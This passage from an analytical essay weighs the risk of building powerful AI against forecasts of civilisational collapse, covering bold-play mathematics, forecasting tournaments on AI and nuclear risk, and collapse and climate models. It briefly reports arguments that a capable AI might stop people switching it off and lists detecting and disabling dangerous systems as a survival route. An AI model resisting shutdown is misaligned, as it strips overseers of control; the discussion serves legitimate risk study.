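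Outcomes worse than extinction restore some of the case for caution. Suppose that without AI, a collapse as bad as extinction is 95% likely, that building AI has a 50% chance of failing, and that some failures would be as much worse than extinction as an intact future would be better. Expected utility still favours building AI unless the overall chance of these worse failures exceeds 45%. Buchak's rule with r(q) = q² favours not building it once that chance exceeds about 13%.

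In Pettigrew's example, extinction within a century has a probability of one in a thousand, and a billion years of misery has a probability of only one in a billion. A moderately risk-averse person who applied Buchak's rule to total human happiness would still prefer to help bring about a peaceful end to humanity. Pettigrew offers this as a challenge to those who want to secure a long future, and many people would treat it as a reason to distrust the method. Even if the method is sound, people whose main aim is to keep humanity alive cannot count on risk aversion to support that aim.

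### The mathematics of bold play

In one well-studied case, a person in a desperate position should stake everything. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage analysed it in the 1960s, and Shepp (2009) retells it as the story of a casino gambler whom the mafia will kill unless he repays a debt. Every bet is *subfair*, meaning it loses money on average. Dubins and Savage proved that the gambler can do no better than *bold play*, which means always staking all his money, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

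Suppose a gambler owes $1,000, has $500, and can bet on red at even money on a roulette wheel where red comes up 18 times in 38. If he stakes everything on one spin, he has a 47% chance of paying the debt. If he bets $10 at a time until he reaches $1,000 or goes broke, his chance is about 0.5%. Each bet loses about 5% of the stake on average, and with small bets he usually stakes far more money in total before he finishes.

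This is a reasonable model for Bach's outlook. If ordinary politics makes things slightly worse each year, decades of careful reform could be like the $10 bets, and a single large gamble on AI could be the better chance. But the theorem depends on conditions that may not apply to civilisation.

Staking everything is better than making small bets only if the small bets are unfavourable. If red came up 20 times in 38, the gambler would have a 99.5% chance of surviving by betting $10 at a time, against 53% by staking everything. *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* finds the same pattern when two gamblers play each other: at equilibrium, the player with the odds against them bets boldly and the other bets timidly. Waiting for safer AI is a favourable bet whenever Binder's rule recommends it.

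The case for betting also requires that falling short be as bad as losing everything. The mafia will kill a man with $999 as surely as a man with nothing, which corresponds to a severity ratio of 1. A gambler who could live on whatever he had left, and wanted as much money as possible on average, should not bet at all. A civilisation that might recover from collapse is closer to this gambler.

The large bet must be available on terms as good as those of the small ones. In the casino, every stake has the same chance of winning, but that isn't guaranteed for AI. A gamble on a system nobody understands might have much worse odds than patient reform. *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* also shows that bold play is not necessarily the best strategy under some house limits on the size of a bet.

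Chen (2012) considers a target that rises with inflation, and reports a proof that bold play is still optimal for even-money bets. But Shepp notes that other strategies can do just as well, so staking everything immediately isn't always necessary. For example, a gambler with $375 who stakes it all and then plays boldly has a 34% chance of reaching $1,000. If he stakes only $125 first and then plays boldly, his chance is the same, and he still has $250 if he loses the first bet.

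### Does this justify any desperate act?

A critic may object that this reasoning would justify almost anything. If a collapse as bad as extinction is 95% likely, a scheme that removes just 1% of that danger justifies a 16% risk of killing everyone. The scheme could also be a world dictatorship or a preventive nuclear war, and its supporters would need to claim only a very slight chance of success.

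Defenders of the gamble can answer that each desperate plan must be compared with the others and with every safer remedy, and at most one plan can be the best. A weak and dangerous plan is the best only if civilisation really is doomed otherwise and nothing better exists, and in that case choosing it may not be absurd.

The risk worth accepting also falls quickly when collapse is less certain. If the probability of collapse is 23% instead of 95%, the scheme that removes 1% of the danger justifies a risk of only 0.3%. Most of the alarming conclusions come from treating a disputed forecast as nearly certain.

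*Big Bang, Low Bar* addresses the opposite complaint, that a rule which takes small chances of disaster seriously would forbid almost anything if someone claimed a big enough disaster could follow. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. The paper replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Defenders of the gamble can say the same about collapse, but both replies are only as strong as the evidence for those probabilities.

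The objection still has some force against people who act alone. Suppose that ten groups could each launch a dangerous AI, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that collapse is nearly certain. The chance that at least one group makes this mistake is about 65%. If each group were free to act on its own conclusion, at least one would probably launch because of a false alarm, even if the reasoning is valid. This is a reason to require agreement from people who do not share the group's forecast, although their refusal could prevent the world's rescue if the forecast were correct.

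## Forecasts and surveys that compare AI with climate and war

The earlier examples used invented probabilities of collapse, such as 95% for pessimists and 5% for optimists. Several researchers have tried to estimate the real probabilities. Some compared AI, war and other dangers on a single scale, while others asked specialists about one danger at a time.

### Ord's estimates and his later revision

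McAleese used the best-known single scale for comparing these risks, from Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI, about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 6 from all causes together. These are his own judgements, and he warned readers not to take them as precise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his explanation that they are meant to show "the right order of magnitude". His estimate for AI is about 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, so it would still be higher even if both were considerably wrong.

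Because Ord counts only permanent losses, someone could accept his figure for nuclear war and still expect a collapse that people recover from. McAleese points out that Ord's figure for AI assumes people will work hard to make AI safe, and thinks the risk without that effort would probably be far higher than 10%.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord judged that climate risk had fallen since he wrote *The Precipice* and nuclear risk had risen, while the news on AI and pandemics was mixed. He gave no new figures. He had rounded most of the old ones to the nearest factor of ten, and none had moved that far.

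Ord lowered his estimate of the climate risk because extreme warming, where he saw most of the existential risk, now looks less likely. Emissions are no longer on track to follow the highest of the four standard pathways that climate scientists use. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. But the new range also makes very mild warming less likely, so it is less reassuring to someone who fears that moderate warming could bring down governments.

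Before Russia invaded Ukraine, Ord wrote in his book that a war between great powers seemed "almost unthinkable" in the 2020s. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons could not be renewed beyond February 2026, and Ord thought stockpiles would probably grow. Even if nuclear risk rose tenfold from his 2020 figure, it would still be only a tenth of the risk he gave for AI.

### The 2022 tournament

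*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute collected estimates from many more people between June and October 2022. The participants were 80 specialists in the main dangers and 89 *superforecasters*, who have a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. They forecast alone at first, then joined teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to change one another's minds.

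The institute could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so it used *reciprocal scoring* for distant dates. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted the other participants' forecasts, and those who predicted the others best earned the most. The institute also awarded prizes for persuasive explanations.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. This is much milder than the AI catastrophe or the collapse in the earlier calculations, so "mass death" is a clearer name for it. The tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000. The median superforecaster put the chance of mass death from any cause by 2100 at 9%, and of extinction at 1%. The median specialist gave 20% and 6%.

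Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause mass death by 2100 (4% against 2.1%), but AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). Among specialists assessing the danger from their own field, the estimates were higher for AI on both outcomes. According to a companion article by the institute, AI specialists gave AI a 12% chance of causing mass death and a 3% chance of causing extinction, while nuclear specialists gave nuclear weapons 8% and 0.55%.

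The teams' written arguments help to explain the reversal. A nuclear war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and people on remote islands or in the Arctic would not be targets. Some participants argued similarly that an AI would have little reason to put effort into hunting down remote communities. Others replied that a capable AI might prevent people from switching it off, or use up the resources they need to live.

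These answers also give an estimate of the severity ratio. Dividing the superforecasters' figure for extinction by their figure for mass death suggests that about 2% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about 18% of AI catastrophes. If extinction is the only loss that matters in the long run, a nuclear catastrophe is about a tenth as bad as an AI catastrophe. The specialists' figures give a ratio of a little over a quarter. Dividing one median by another gives only a rough estimate, but both ratios are well below 1.

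The order of the dangers also changes with the date. For the period to 2030, AI specialists put the chance of mass death from AI at 0.35%, while nuclear specialists put the chance from nuclear weapons at 1%. Their forecasts for the period to 2050 were 5% for AI and 3.4% for nuclear weapons. Two people who accept these forecasts could therefore rank the dangers differently if one is worried about the next few years and the other about the century.

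The tournament had no question on how likely climate change was to cause mass death or extinction. The closest question was whether world production of the main crops would fall by at least 70% within three years. Williams reports, in a summary of the tournament's wider questions, that both groups put the chance of this happening by 2100 at about 6%. Most participants thought nuclear war was the most likely cause, although some also mentioned climate change.

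### Nuclear war on its own

In 2024 the institute published a larger study of nuclear risk, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The specialists' median was 5%, or about 0.25% a year. For collapse to be 95% likely within 50 years, the annual risk of collapse would have to be roughly 25 times that.

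For nuclear specialists, this study has largely replaced the tournament, which included only 13 of them. The tournament's threshold was 10% of humanity, or about 800 million deaths, some 80 times the later study's 10 million, yet its specialists still put the chance of that happening by 2050 at 3.4%. Perhaps specialists believe that a nuclear war which kills 10 million people would probably go on to kill hundreds of millions. They may also give similar answers whatever death toll they are asked about, in which case neither figure should be relied on much.

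Forecasts of nuclear use are only a partial guide to great-power war, because such a war need not become nuclear and a smaller power could use a nuclear weapon. Participants in the tournament forecast which country would be the first to use a nuclear weapon against another nuclear power or its ally by 2030. Superforecasters gave a 97.3% chance that none would, and the four or five nuclear specialists who answered gave 93.4%. Both groups thought Russia was the most likely to do so.

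Forecasts of this kind also don't settle what a government should do about the risk, because two advisers can agree on every probability and still recommend different policies. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a pilot study of how far forecasters and specialists agree about nuclear escalation, quotes an account of such a disagreement during the Cuban missile crisis. The hawks favoured whatever was most likely to remove the missiles, even if it carried a small risk of disaster, while the doves favoured whatever made nuclear war least likely, even if the missiles stayed.

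### Surveys about AI on its own

Older surveys of AI researchers are now mainly of historical interest. McAleese cites a 2014 survey in which experts gave, on average, an 18% chance that human-level AI would cause an existential catastrophe. A 2016 survey by the research group AI Impacts found a median estimate of a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, so the 5% should not be used as researchers' current estimate.

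The AI Impacts question is also worded differently from the tournament's. In the version that appears in Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The question has no deadline, and although the example given for the worst category is human extinction, a respondent could also include a permanent tyranny.

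A newer study uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a panel of 272 experts assembled by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who published the results in June 2026. The panel considered 24 kinds of AI risk and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to become catastrophic, which meant causing more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A single very expensive cyber attack could qualify, so these results can't be compared with estimates of the chance of extinction.

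The table sets out the main estimates. Where it gives two figures, the first comes from superforecasters and the second from specialists.

| Danger | Outcome | Date | Respondents | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Tournament: 88 superforecasters / 30 AI specialists | 2.1% / 12% |
| Nuclear weapons | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Tournament: 88 superforecasters / 13 nuclear specialists | 4% / 8% |
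| Any cause | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Tournament: superforecasters / specialists | 9% / 20% |
| AI | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | Tournament: 88 superforecasters / 29 AI specialists | 0.38% / 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | Tournament: 88 superforecasters / 13 nuclear specialists | 0.074% / 0.55% |
| Any cause | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | Tournament: superforecasters / specialists | 1% / 6% |
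| Any cause | World crop production falls by 70% | 2100 | Tournament: superforecasters / specialists | About 6% / about 6% |
| Nuclear weapons | At least 10 million deaths | 2045 | Williams and colleagues: 110 specialists | 5% |
| AI that exists | "Extremely bad" long-run effect | None | AI Impacts, 2016: AI researchers | 5% |
| AI | Existential catastrophe | About 2120 | Ord alone | 10% |
| Nuclear war or climate change | Existential catastrophe | About 2120 | Ord alone | 0.1% each |

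### How far these figures are from near-certain collapse

None of these sources finds collapse nearly certain. The highest total in the table is the specialists' 20% chance of mass death by 2100, which includes disasters caused by AI. Spread over the 78 years from the tournament to 2100, that is about 0.3% a year. A pessimist who thinks collapse is 95% likely within 50 years is assuming an annual risk about 20 times as high.

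A defender of the collapse argument can fairly object that the questions were about sudden mass death. Bach, for example, fears the end of technological civilisation more than the end of the species. If institutions and industry decayed over a century and the population shrank slowly, that would not count as a catastrophe in the tournament.

Some of its other questions, however, would have shown whether forecasters expected that kind of decline. The median superforecaster expected 87% of Americans to describe themselves as very or fairly happy in 2100, and the median specialist 85%, compared with 86% in 2019. Both groups expected a smaller share of the world's population to live under autocracy than in 2022. They also expected centuries to pass before half of American adults decided against having children, or more children, because of worry about the future. These signs are indirect and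 mostly about one rich country, but people who thought civilisation was failing would be unlikely to give these answers.

The public is gloomier. In a survey of college graduates that ran alongside the tournament, the median respondent put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 10% and expected humanity to die out in 2500, compared with the superforecasters' median of the year 15,000. But even the public's answers are far from a forecast of near-certain collapse within the lifetime of anyone now alive.

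The superforecasters' figures could support taking the gamble even if civilisation is not doomed. Their 9% total leaves about a 7% chance of mass death from causes other than AI. If mass death is equally bad whatever causes it, and building AI carries the 2.1% risk they gave, AI would only have to remove about 29% of the other danger to be worth building. The specialists attributed 12 of their 20 percentage points to AI, so on their figures the gamble would not be worth taking even if AI removed all the other danger.

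There are three problems with using the superforecasters' figures like this. First, if a mass death from another cause is only a tenth as bad as one from AI, as their own extinction forecasts suggest for nuclear war, then even a perfect remedy would justify a risk of only 0.7%. Second, a 7% chance over 78 years is about 0.09% a year, and at that rate Binder's rule for waiting implies that people should wait until the AI risk falls to about 1%, if research lowers it by 10% a year. Third, the 2.1% is not the risk of building AI.

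### From an overall estimate to the risk of building

The superforecasters estimated the chance that AI causes mass death by 2100, including futures in which nobody builds a dangerous AI by then. Someone deciding whether to build one needs to know the risk *if it is built*, which is higher.

Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher, estimated the risk of AI catastrophe by breaking it into steps. Hadshar reports that he gave a 65% chance that it becomes possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI systems that can plan and pursue power and, if so, an 80% chance that there are strong incentives to build and deploy them. The chance that both conditions hold is therefore 52%. He put the overall chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. All of that risk falls within the 52%, so if both conditions hold, the risk is 5 divided by 52, or nearly 10%. Someone willing to accept a risk of up to 7% would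 accept the overall risk but not the risk once both conditions hold, even though both figures come from the same estimates.

After the tournament, the institute asked some participants how likely extinction by 2100 would be if AGI existed by 2070. The superforecasters who answered gave a median of 1%, having earlier put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.225%. The specialists' estimate rose from 2% to 6%.

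This comparison exaggerates the change, because the second question asked about extinction from any cause. In the main tournament, superforecasters had put extinction from all causes at 1%, with AI responsible for 0.38 percentage points. If the remaining 0.6 points would be there with or without AGI, that leaves only about 0.4% for AI, less than double the original estimate. But the other dangers the tournament asked about by name add up to less than 0.1%. If those are the only dangers besides AI, AI accounts for about 0.9%, four times the original estimate.

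The correction gets smaller as powerful AI becomes more certain. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports forecasts from a panel that the institute surveys repeatedly about AI. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, on a demanding definition. Dividing a risk estimate for 2100 by 0.8 raises it by a quarter. The correction is larger for earlier dates. The experts' median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance by then. An estimate of AI risk up to 2050 would have to be multiplied by about two and a half.

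A better method is to ask about specific futures from the start. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round of questions to the same panel about how likely a major catastrophe from any source is to kill more than 10% of humanity, and how likely AI is to cause one directly. Many of the questions specified how far AI had progressed.

Forecasts of war need the opposite correction. The baseline is a world without the AI in question, but people who estimated nuclear risk were thinking of the real future, in which AI might provoke a war or help to prevent one. Some tournament teams named nuclear weapons as one way AI could kill people, so such a war could count as both a nuclear and an AI catastrophe. If wars started by AI accounted for one of the superforecasters' four percentage points for nuclear weapons, the baseline risk would be 3%. Comparing 4% with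 the AI risk would then treat part of the harm from AI as a reason to build it.

### Who answered, and how they were asked

People who join an existential-risk tournament are not typical specialists. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, where existential risk is a common concern. A reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. If so, the experts' estimates may be too high for every danger.

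The answers partly fit that suspicion. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease. This may reflect temperament, or a shared belief that the world is badly governed. Either way, it is unusual to be pessimistic about civilisation but optimistic about AI.

Estimates of small probabilities depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, their estimates of the risk of extinction fell by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, thought that the wording would affect tournament participants less, because the specialists had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much weaker effect would be enough to reverse the superforecasters'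 ranking of AI and nuclear weapons as extinction risks if it changed one estimate more than the other.

In their peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of argument, despite rewards for persuasion. Some participants partly blamed the format, which required them to read hurried notes from strangers and often wait days for a reply. The disagreement also persisted because no result was available to show either group that it was wrong.

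### The missing track record

Nobody can learn from wrong forecasts of human extinction as weather forecasters learn from theirs, and even lesser catastrophes are too rare to help much. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) notes that feedback on accuracy is slow and that there are few good short-term signs of long-run outcomes. The tournament's reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted others' answers, was one response to this problem. Participants who did this best also tended to give lower estimates of risk. But the superforecasters did better mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom may have been discussing forecasts together for years.

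Nuclear forecasters also disagreed about what to count. No nuclear war has killed 10% of humanity, so one starting rate is zero. Counting any hostile use gives one or two events in 77 years, depending on whether Hiroshima and Nagasaki count separately. One team wrote that such choices change the answer by a factor of ten or more. Some participants used the *rule of three*, a statistical shortcut for events that have never happened. If something has not occurred in n years, the rule puts its yearly chance at no more than about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

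With 77 years of data, that limit is 3.9% a year, which would make a nuclear catastrophe about 95% likely by 2100. So the absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't refute the view that one is nearly certain this century. But 3.9% is the highest rate the record allows, not the most likely one. The record is also compatible with a yearly risk of one in a million, and choosing between these rates requires evidence about how wars start and spread.

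Estimates of AI risk rely on arguments even more than estimates of nuclear risk do. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of the steps towards disaster. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) instead lists four ways humanity could survive: technical barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban the research, the AI's goals keep it from destroying us, or people can detect and disable dangerous systems. The probability of doom is the product of the chances that each way fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. That is about 6% if each chance of failure is 50%, and 41% if each is 80%. Fairly ordinary disagreements about each step therefore produce very different estimates.

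Dung argues that the two methods err in opposite directions. Listing routes to disaster underestimates the risk, because the list will leave some out. A list of ways to survive will also be incomplete, missing for example a world where many powerful AIs keep one another in check, and so it overestimates the risk. He suggests using both methods to find a range. This works only if the probabilities for the listed routes are sound, and those are still judgements.

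By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, which allows a limited test of its forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, but individuals in both groups failed to beat a rule that continued the existing trend. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk, so neither people who fear AI nor people who don't can yet point to a better record.

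Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July 2025. Both groups were also too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they removed 0.01 million.

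Faster progress makes the tournament's overall estimates of AI risk for 2030 and 2050 look too low, because participants underestimated the chance of powerful AI arriving by then. It doesn't show that they were wrong about how dangerous such an AI would be, but people will have to decide whether to build it sooner than most participants expected, and with less safety research completed.

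## Simulations of climate damage, nuclear war and system collapse

None of the forecasters came close to saying that collapse is nearly certain, but a few scientists and environmental writers do say so. They base this on models of forests, minerals, harvests and temperatures. If the models are sound, they could be stronger evidence than the forecasters' opinions.

### Deforestation and a 90% chance of collapse

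In 2020 the physicists Mauro Bologna and Gerardo Aquino published a model in which humanity had less than a 10% chance of avoiding catastrophic collapse, even on their most optimistic estimates. The journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2020), in *Deforestation is driving 90% chance of collapse in decades*, reported that the collapse would come within two to four decades if deforestation continued. This prediction is almost the same as the first premise of the collapse argument, but it adds a timescale.

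Aquino and Bologna (2021), in *Effect of decreasing population growth-rate on deforestation and population sustainability*, restate the model before extending it. It has two main equations, where N is the number of people and R is the area of forest:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/(βR))

dR/dt = r′R(1 − R/R_c) − a₀NR

In the first equation, the population grows at a rate r until it reaches βR, where R is the area of forest and β is the number of people each square kilometre of it can support. In the second, forest regrows at a rate r′ towards its original area R_c, about 60 million square kilometres, while each person clears a fixed fraction a₀ of whatever remains. A large population shrinks the forest, which can then support fewer people, and beyond a certain point the population has to crash.

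In Bologna and Aquino's model, civilisation can avoid collapse only through technology. Energy use doubles about every two years, with random pauses, and civilisation survives if it can capture the Sun's whole output (with a "Dyson sphere" of collectors) before the forest passes the point of no return. That output is more than ten trillion times what humanity uses now. Bologna and Aquino ran the model many times with different pauses and counted how often civilisation reached that level in time.

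The 90% therefore reflects random variation in technological growth, assuming that everything else in the model is right. In Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula, it is the probability of collapse *if the argument is sound*. Someone who gives the model a 10% chance of being sound, and puts the chance of collapse at 5% if it is unsound, should put the overall chance of collapse at about 13.5%.

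Even 10% may be too high, because the result depends on β, which Aquino and Bologna put between 170 and 700. They get the lower figure by dividing a maximum population of ten billion by the original forest area, and they justify this method by saying that it matched archaeological data from Easter Island. But about 40 million square kilometres of forest remain, so a β of 170 implies that the Earth can support only 6.8 billion people. The model starts with 7.5 billion, so the population should already have been shrinking by about 0.1% a year, when it was growing by about 1%.

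The higher figure, 700, comes from actual population growth. In the 2021 paper, Aquino and Bologna let the growth rate fall by 1.7% a year, as it has since 1960. With β at 700, this raises the chance of avoiding collapse from 10–20% to more than 90%. With β below 600, the chance stays very low. They call the lower values more realistic because the growth data cover a short period and may reflect temporary fluctuations. That is a fair reason to doubt 700, but it doesn't justify using a value that is inconsistent with the present population.

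The model also treats forest as the only thing that supports people, although much of the land people clear becomes farmland. Farms do depend on forests to some extent for rainfall and soil, but the model works only if that dependence is strictly proportional. It also assumes that people never clear forest more slowly, however little is left. Cutting down fewer trees is a much easier way to avoid collapse than building a Dyson sphere, and Ahmed himself noted that deforestation had begun to slow over the previous two decades.

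### *The Limits to Growth* and its recalibrations

A more elaborate case for collapse goes back to the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) summarises the book as concluding that continued pursuit of economic growth would lead to a decline in food production, industrial output and ultimately population within this century. The book's computer model, World3, simulates how stocks of people, factories, farmland, resources and pollution affect one another. In its "standard run", resources become harder to extract, so industry must put more of its capital into extraction and less into replacing worn-out factories and supporting farms. Industrial output falls first, followed by food production and then population.

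In that run, industrial decline starts in the mid-2020s and population decline in the mid-2030s, according to an article on the website Resilience. Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted a 2005 version of World3 to match data on world development as closely as possible. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses in the coming decade, though most of the peaks are higher and arrive a few years later. Graham Turner's earlier comparisons, which Herrington cites, also found that the data fitted a collapse scenario best.

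A model's good fit to past data is weaker evidence for its forecast than it seems, because two models can match fifty years of economic growth equally well and disagree completely about what comes next. The later decline in World3 depends on quantities such as the remaining stock of resources and the harm from long-lasting pollution. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), who calibrated World3 against data from 1995 to 2012 in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, acknowledge that available data cannot easily test assumptions about these quantities. One of the parameters that Nebel and colleagues had to change most was the delay before pollution takes effect. When researchers adjust many parameters at once, an error in one can hide an error in another.

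*Are we on the Edge of Collapse?*, a blog post supporting World3, accepts that such models illustrate possible futures instead of predicting them, but argues that a collapse may now be close enough to forecast like the path of a tropical storm. But nobody has observed a world economy run out of resources, so forecasters lack the thousands of past cases that meteorologists have for storms. *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* compares the recalibrated industrial curve with motor vehicle production. This at least checks the model against new data, but vehicle production can fall for many reasons unrelated to resources. The next ten years will provide a better test, because the recalibrated model will have failed if world industrial output is still rising in the late 2030s.

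World3 also gives no probabilities. Each run shows what follows from one set of assumptions, so going from a simulated collapse to the claim that "collapse is 95% likely" requires a separate judgement about the model. A peak followed by a decline also need not mean losing most of the world's population or productive capacity.

If World3 is right, it may even count against AI. Growth in material production causes the collapse in the standard run, so an AI that raised growth to 10% a year, as in Jones's model, would bring the collapse forward unless it also sharply reduced resource use and pollution per unit of output. Someone who relies on *The Limits to Growth* for the first premise has to explain why AI would make that reduction as well as raise growth.

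### Bendell's *Deep Adaptation*

Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability leadership, reached a similar conclusion without a model. In his 2018 paper *Deep Adaptation*, he reviewed climate research, including work on rapid Arctic warming and possible methane releases, and concluded that climate change would inevitably cause societies to collapse in the near term. He presented this as his own interpretation of the evidence. In 2020 Thomas Nicholas, Galen Hall and Colleen Schmidt objected that he had overstated the danger from methane and that his sources did not show that collapse was inevitable.

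Bendell revised the paper that year but kept his central view. The best defence of him is that people have to start preparing for a collapse before scientists can prove that one is coming. This would be a good reason to prepare even if the chance of collapse were 10%, but it isn't evidence that the chance is 95%. Bendell proposes building resilience, giving up some habits and possessions, and restoring older ways of living, so his followers already have a third option in mind.

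### How much warming to expect

The current projections are bad, though they have improved on those of a few years ago. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives the main figures from the UN Environment Programme's latest *Emissions Gap Report*, published in October 2026:

| What governments do | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.8°C |
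| Carry out their climate pledges in full | 2.6°C |
| Also meet their net-zero targets | About 2.1°C |
| Cut emissions by 45% by 2035 and keep cutting | Back to about 1.5°C, after a peak of 1.7–1.8°C |

The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C. A separate report from the same UN programme, which Carrier Management (2026) covered in September, put warming under current policies at roughly 2.6°C, so these estimates are not precise to a hundredth of a degree, and barely to a tenth. The estimate for current policies was 3.1°C in 2024 and 2.8°C in 2025, according to IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* (2025). That estimate has now stopped falling. The outlook under the pledges got worse this year. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) attributes this to the United States leaving the Paris accord and to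 upward revisions of past emissions.

These are central estimates, and the climate could respond more strongly. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a best estimate of 2.7°C of warming late in the century for an intermediate emissions pathway, with a very likely range of 2.1 to 3.5°C. On current policies, warming would continue after 2100.

According to the UN report, every five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the present level adds about 0.1°C to peak warming. Waiting ten years for a safer AI would therefore add only about 0.2°C, even if the AI could end all emissions on its first day. To bring warming back down to 1.5°C, the AI would also have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, and the UN report describes removal on that scale as doubtful.

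### Tipping points and the neglected extremes

Some of the damage may not increase smoothly with emissions, even if warming does. A *tipping point* is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself, even if temperatures stop rising. *Earth Set to Overshoot Critical Global Warming Threshold, UN Warns* (2026) lists the destabilisation of major ice sheets and the degradation of the Amazon rainforest as examples, and says that both the size and the duration of warming make such changes more likely. Frozen ground, ocean circulation and coral reefs are also at risk. The exact thresholds are unknown, but if one lay within the next 0.2°C, a ten-year delay could matter much more than the average suggests.

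Irreversible climate damage would not necessarily end civilisation. An ice sheet can take centuries or longer to melt after it passes its threshold, so although the melting would be a disaster for coastal cities, there would still be time to move them. Tipping points support a forecast of collapse only if the damage comes faster than societies can adapt or sets off something else, such as a war over food.

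*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reviews the evidence on the worst outcomes. Like Ord, the philosopher William MacAskill judged the direct risk of extinction from climate change to be very low. But one model suggests that at a carbon dioxide concentration of 1,300 parts per million, about three times today's, a common type of low cloud could break up and add another 8°C of warming. The modellers describe the uncertainties as substantial, and on the projections above, emissions are not heading towards that concentration. The review also cites work arguing that civilisation would survive the loss of species unless it reached an unlikely extreme, such as 90% of biodiversity.

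Bach and Bendell mainly fear the end of industrial society, so low estimates of direct extinction don't refute them. A better argument for them comes from Luke Kemp and colleagues, who wrote in 2022 that the worst outcomes of climate change are "dangerously unexplored". They pointed out that warming could worsen other threats as well as do harm directly. Most studies of climate damage look at one effect at a time, such as crop yields or deaths from heat, and so could miss a chain of failures in which drought leads to famine, then war, then the breakdown of trade.

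This ignorance is a good reason to distrust a very low figure, but it can't justify a very high one on its own. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament implied about a 7% chance of mass death by 2100 from causes other than AI. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the neglected chains of failure raise the true figure to 50%. The weighted average is then about 11%. To reach 95% this way, someone would have to be almost sure that the unexplored possibilities are fatal, which would require evidence from exploring them.

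### From burning cities to failed harvests

Simulations of nuclear war predict far more sudden damage. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) describes how it would happen. Warheads start fires in cities. If there is enough to burn and the weather is right, the fires merge into a *firestorm*, with a strong column of rising air that carries soot upwards. Soot in the lower atmosphere usually comes down within days or weeks, much of it in rain. Soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years and block sunlight across the world. Land then cools quickly, rainfall changes within about two weeks, and crops fail. Farmers would have almost no time to adapt to this nuclear winter, compared with decades for global warming.

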